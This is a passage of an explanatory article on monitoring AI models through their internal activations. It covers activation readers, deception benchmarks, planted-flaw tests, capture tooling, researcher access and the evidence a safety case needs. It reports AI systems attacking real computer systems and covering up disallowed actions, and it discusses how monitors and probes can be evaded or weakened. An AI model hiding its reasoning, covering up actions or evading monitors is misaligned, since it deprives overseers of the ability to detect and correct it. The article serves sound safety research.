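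Anthropic's priorities have nonetheless moved closer to DeepMind's. Over the past year, Lindsey's team has shifted towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring misaligned behaviour that models don't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise. One practical reason for the shift, according to Lindsey, is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking".

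Investigating one incident is less ambitious than proving that a model is safe. If a model adds a security flaw to monitoring code, for example, Google DeepMind wants to find out whether the model was confused or scheming, because the two call for very different responses. The researchers only need enough evidence to decide between explanations of a single action, and they can take their time. Current methods are well suited to this, but such investigations don't provide a way to reliably detect problems in everything a model does.

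### Training readers of activations

The third strategy is to train language models to describe activations, and to rely on larger models and more varied training data to improve the descriptions. This way, researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for or how the network stores them. Scale may help, since Karvonen and colleagues found that their activation oracles did better on unfamiliar tasks with each kind of training data they added. The reader in a natural language autoencoder also starts as a copy of the model it reads, so a more capable model has a more capable reader.

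The best evidence comes from Anthropic's audits, in which explanations from a natural language autoencoder led auditors to the training data behind Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian, and helped agents find a motive that researchers had planted in another model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and trained autoencoders for popular open models, so other researchers can check how well the results hold up. Lindsey says that translating activations into text is proving tractable, but that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult.

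The strongest objection is that a better reader may just be more convincing when it is wrong. The training rewards text from which a second model can rebuild the activation, and false details persisted as training continued, so more compute might produce richer explanations that are no more truthful. The reader also starts as a copy of the monitored model, so if that model is inclined to deceive, the reader might be too. The planted-motive test is mildly reassuring because the reader revealed a motive that its starting weights had learned to hide, but the test covered only one motive.

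The three strategies can check one another. A reader could suggest that a model is hiding something, a simple experiment could test this, and circuit tracing could show how the model produces the behaviour. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used circuit tracing to check an explanation of how Opus 4.6 had reached an arithmetic answer.

### Benchmarks and models with known flaws

Existing public tests each cover only part of what a monitor will face. Liars' Bench includes several kinds of lie and four models, but doesn't test whether a monitor still works after a model is updated. Duan tested probes across updates, but on properties that are much easier to label than lying. Bakker and Louizos moved probes between different companies' models, but didn't test deception. A benchmark that varied the kind of lie, the model's version and its developer would let researchers see whether a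 method that works on new kinds of lie also works on a new model.

Such a benchmark would need to fix each monitor's threshold before the change and then report how many bad cases the monitor still catches. If every test case were published, developers could tune their monitors to the test, and models might learn the cases during training. The organisers would probably have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

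Researchers can test methods on models with planted flaws, where the right answer is known. Anthropic has given a model a hidden goal and had researchers who didn't know the goal try to find it, and Cywinski and colleagues have released secret-keeping models for others to practise on. Google DeepMind welcomes these exercises but holds them to a high standard, because a planted flaw may be unlike one that develops during ordinary training, and a method could succeed by picking up traces of the special training.

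Natural examples avoid this problem but are harder to find and label. DeepMind used language models to look for them in Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts, which should contain any behaviour that reinforcement learning rewarded. The researchers found signs that the model recognised when it was being tested, and odd expressions of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". Researchers outside the company can't search these transcripts.

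### Reading activations at serving speed

The residual stream of a 50-layer model like the one in the earlier example takes up about 0.8 gigabytes per 1,000 tokens at two bytes per number. A server processing 10,000 tokens a second would have to move about 8 gigabytes every second to save it all. A probe can avoid this by running on the same chip as the model and sending out only its score. But investigators who want to examine activations later, or send them to a separate reader, have to move them off the chip.

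Ordinary tools are poor at reading a model's internal states. PyTorch, the software in which developers write most language models, can record what goes in and out of a model's parts but not what happens inside them, and recording this can slow the model considerably. Programs that serve models to users expose only a few internal values, each in its own way, so a monitor made for one program may not work with another.

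*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a tool that records activations by adding a small operation at any chosen point in the model. The operation copies the activation into a reserved area of the chip's memory, and a separate process moves the copy to the main computer while the model keeps running. DMI-Lib slowed batch processing by 0.4–6.8% and live serving under moderate load by about 6%. Comparable tools added 2 to 15 times as much delay.

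Yu and colleagues found that copying the activation left the model's output identical to the last bit at most of the points they tested. At a few points, copying stopped the software from merging steps and slightly changed the output. Reading attention scores required further changes, because fast attention software never stores them separately.

A chip can also only send out data at a limited rate. If the model produces activations faster than that, the operator has to either slow the model or leave some requests unrecorded. Skipping requests during busy periods may be fine for research, but a safety monitor has to check every request because any of them might be harmful. A developer could reduce the load by saving activations from fewer layers, but would need to know in advance which layers matter.

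### Access for outside researchers

Most outside research uses open models, and it is unclear how well the results apply to the strongest closed ones. Goodfire has studied neurons in open models with up to trillions of parameters, so outsiders can work at large scale. But they can't check a company's claims about its own model, inspect its training records, or find out whether the company's probes still work on an unreleased successor. DeepMind acknowledges that being among the first to study a new model makes discoveries easier. Wider access would let more people make such discoveries and let outsiders evaluate companies' monitors.

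In 2025, Amodei encouraged academics and independent researchers to work on interpretability, noting that much of it doesn't need huge computing power. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He opposed requiring the tests themselves, because the methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should require.

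By November 2026, Amodei was asking for much more. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he wants laws that require risk assessments and independent testing and let regulators block models. He also wants evaluators inside companies, with access similar to an employee's. These proposals cover AI safety generally, but evaluators with that access might be able to test internal monitors directly.

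The main argument against wider access is security. Anyone who can freely read a model's activations may be close to having access to its weights, and someone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards. According to Mathur, Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithms. Detailed knowledge of a monitor could also help attackers evade it, or could end up in training data and teach models to evade it.

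Some forms of access avoid most of these risks. Evaluators could work inside the secure environment, or send their tools to the company and receive only the scores. Anchored probes would suit the second arrangement, because the company could run them without handing over activations. But the evaluators would have to trust the company to run the test honestly, unless one of them watched. Restricted access also favours a few approved groups, and may exclude researchers with less conventional ideas.

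### What a safety argument would require

Amodei expected scans of a model's internals to become a formal part of testing the most capable models. Google DeepMind's team is more cautious. It considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise", and chooses projects that don't depend on high-confidence explanations.

How much evidence a developer needs depends on the monitor's role. If other safeguards would be adequate without it, the developer mostly has to show that its false alarms are manageable. The developer has to show how often the monitor would miss something serious if the model is safe enough to use only because the monitor works.

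The same arithmetic applies to detection rates as to false positives. If a monitor catches 29 out of 29 independent test cases, the developer can be 95% confident that its detection rate is at least 90%. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 out of 299. Test sets of these sizes are achievable, but the calculation is valid only if the test cases resemble the ones the monitor will encounter in use. For example, testing a monitor on a thousand lies that a model was instructed to tell would give little evidence of how well it detects lies that a model tells for its own reasons.

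The developer also has to show that the internal monitor catches cases that other monitors miss. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of bad cases and a probe misses 30%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 6%, but if the probe misses every case that the text monitor misses, together they still miss 20%. The most informative test set would contain only cases that the text monitor missed. Such cases are scarce, since researchers usually confirm deception by reading what the model wrote.

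These results would have to come from the model in use, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a probe without anyone noticing. The developer would need to repeat the tests after every update and show that training hadn't rewarded the model for avoiding the monitor. Testers should also try to defeat the monitor, including by telling the model how it works. Some changes to a model's design could make the monitor unusable. Mathur reports that Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of significant algorithmic advances before using them in training.

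Finally, the argument also depends on how quickly the system can block an action or call in a person after an alarm. A monitor that detects sabotage half an hour after the agent has acted may help an investigation but can't prevent the damage.

Misuse monitors come closest to meeting these conditions, because red-teamers can produce thousands of real attacks and check whether each succeeded. Even so, Anthropic's best evidence is for a probe combined with a text classifier. To test monitors that look for plans a model hasn't written down, developers could insert staged violations into the live system and count how many the monitor catches. This would test the monitor on the current model under realistic conditions, but only against the kinds of violation that someone thought to stage.
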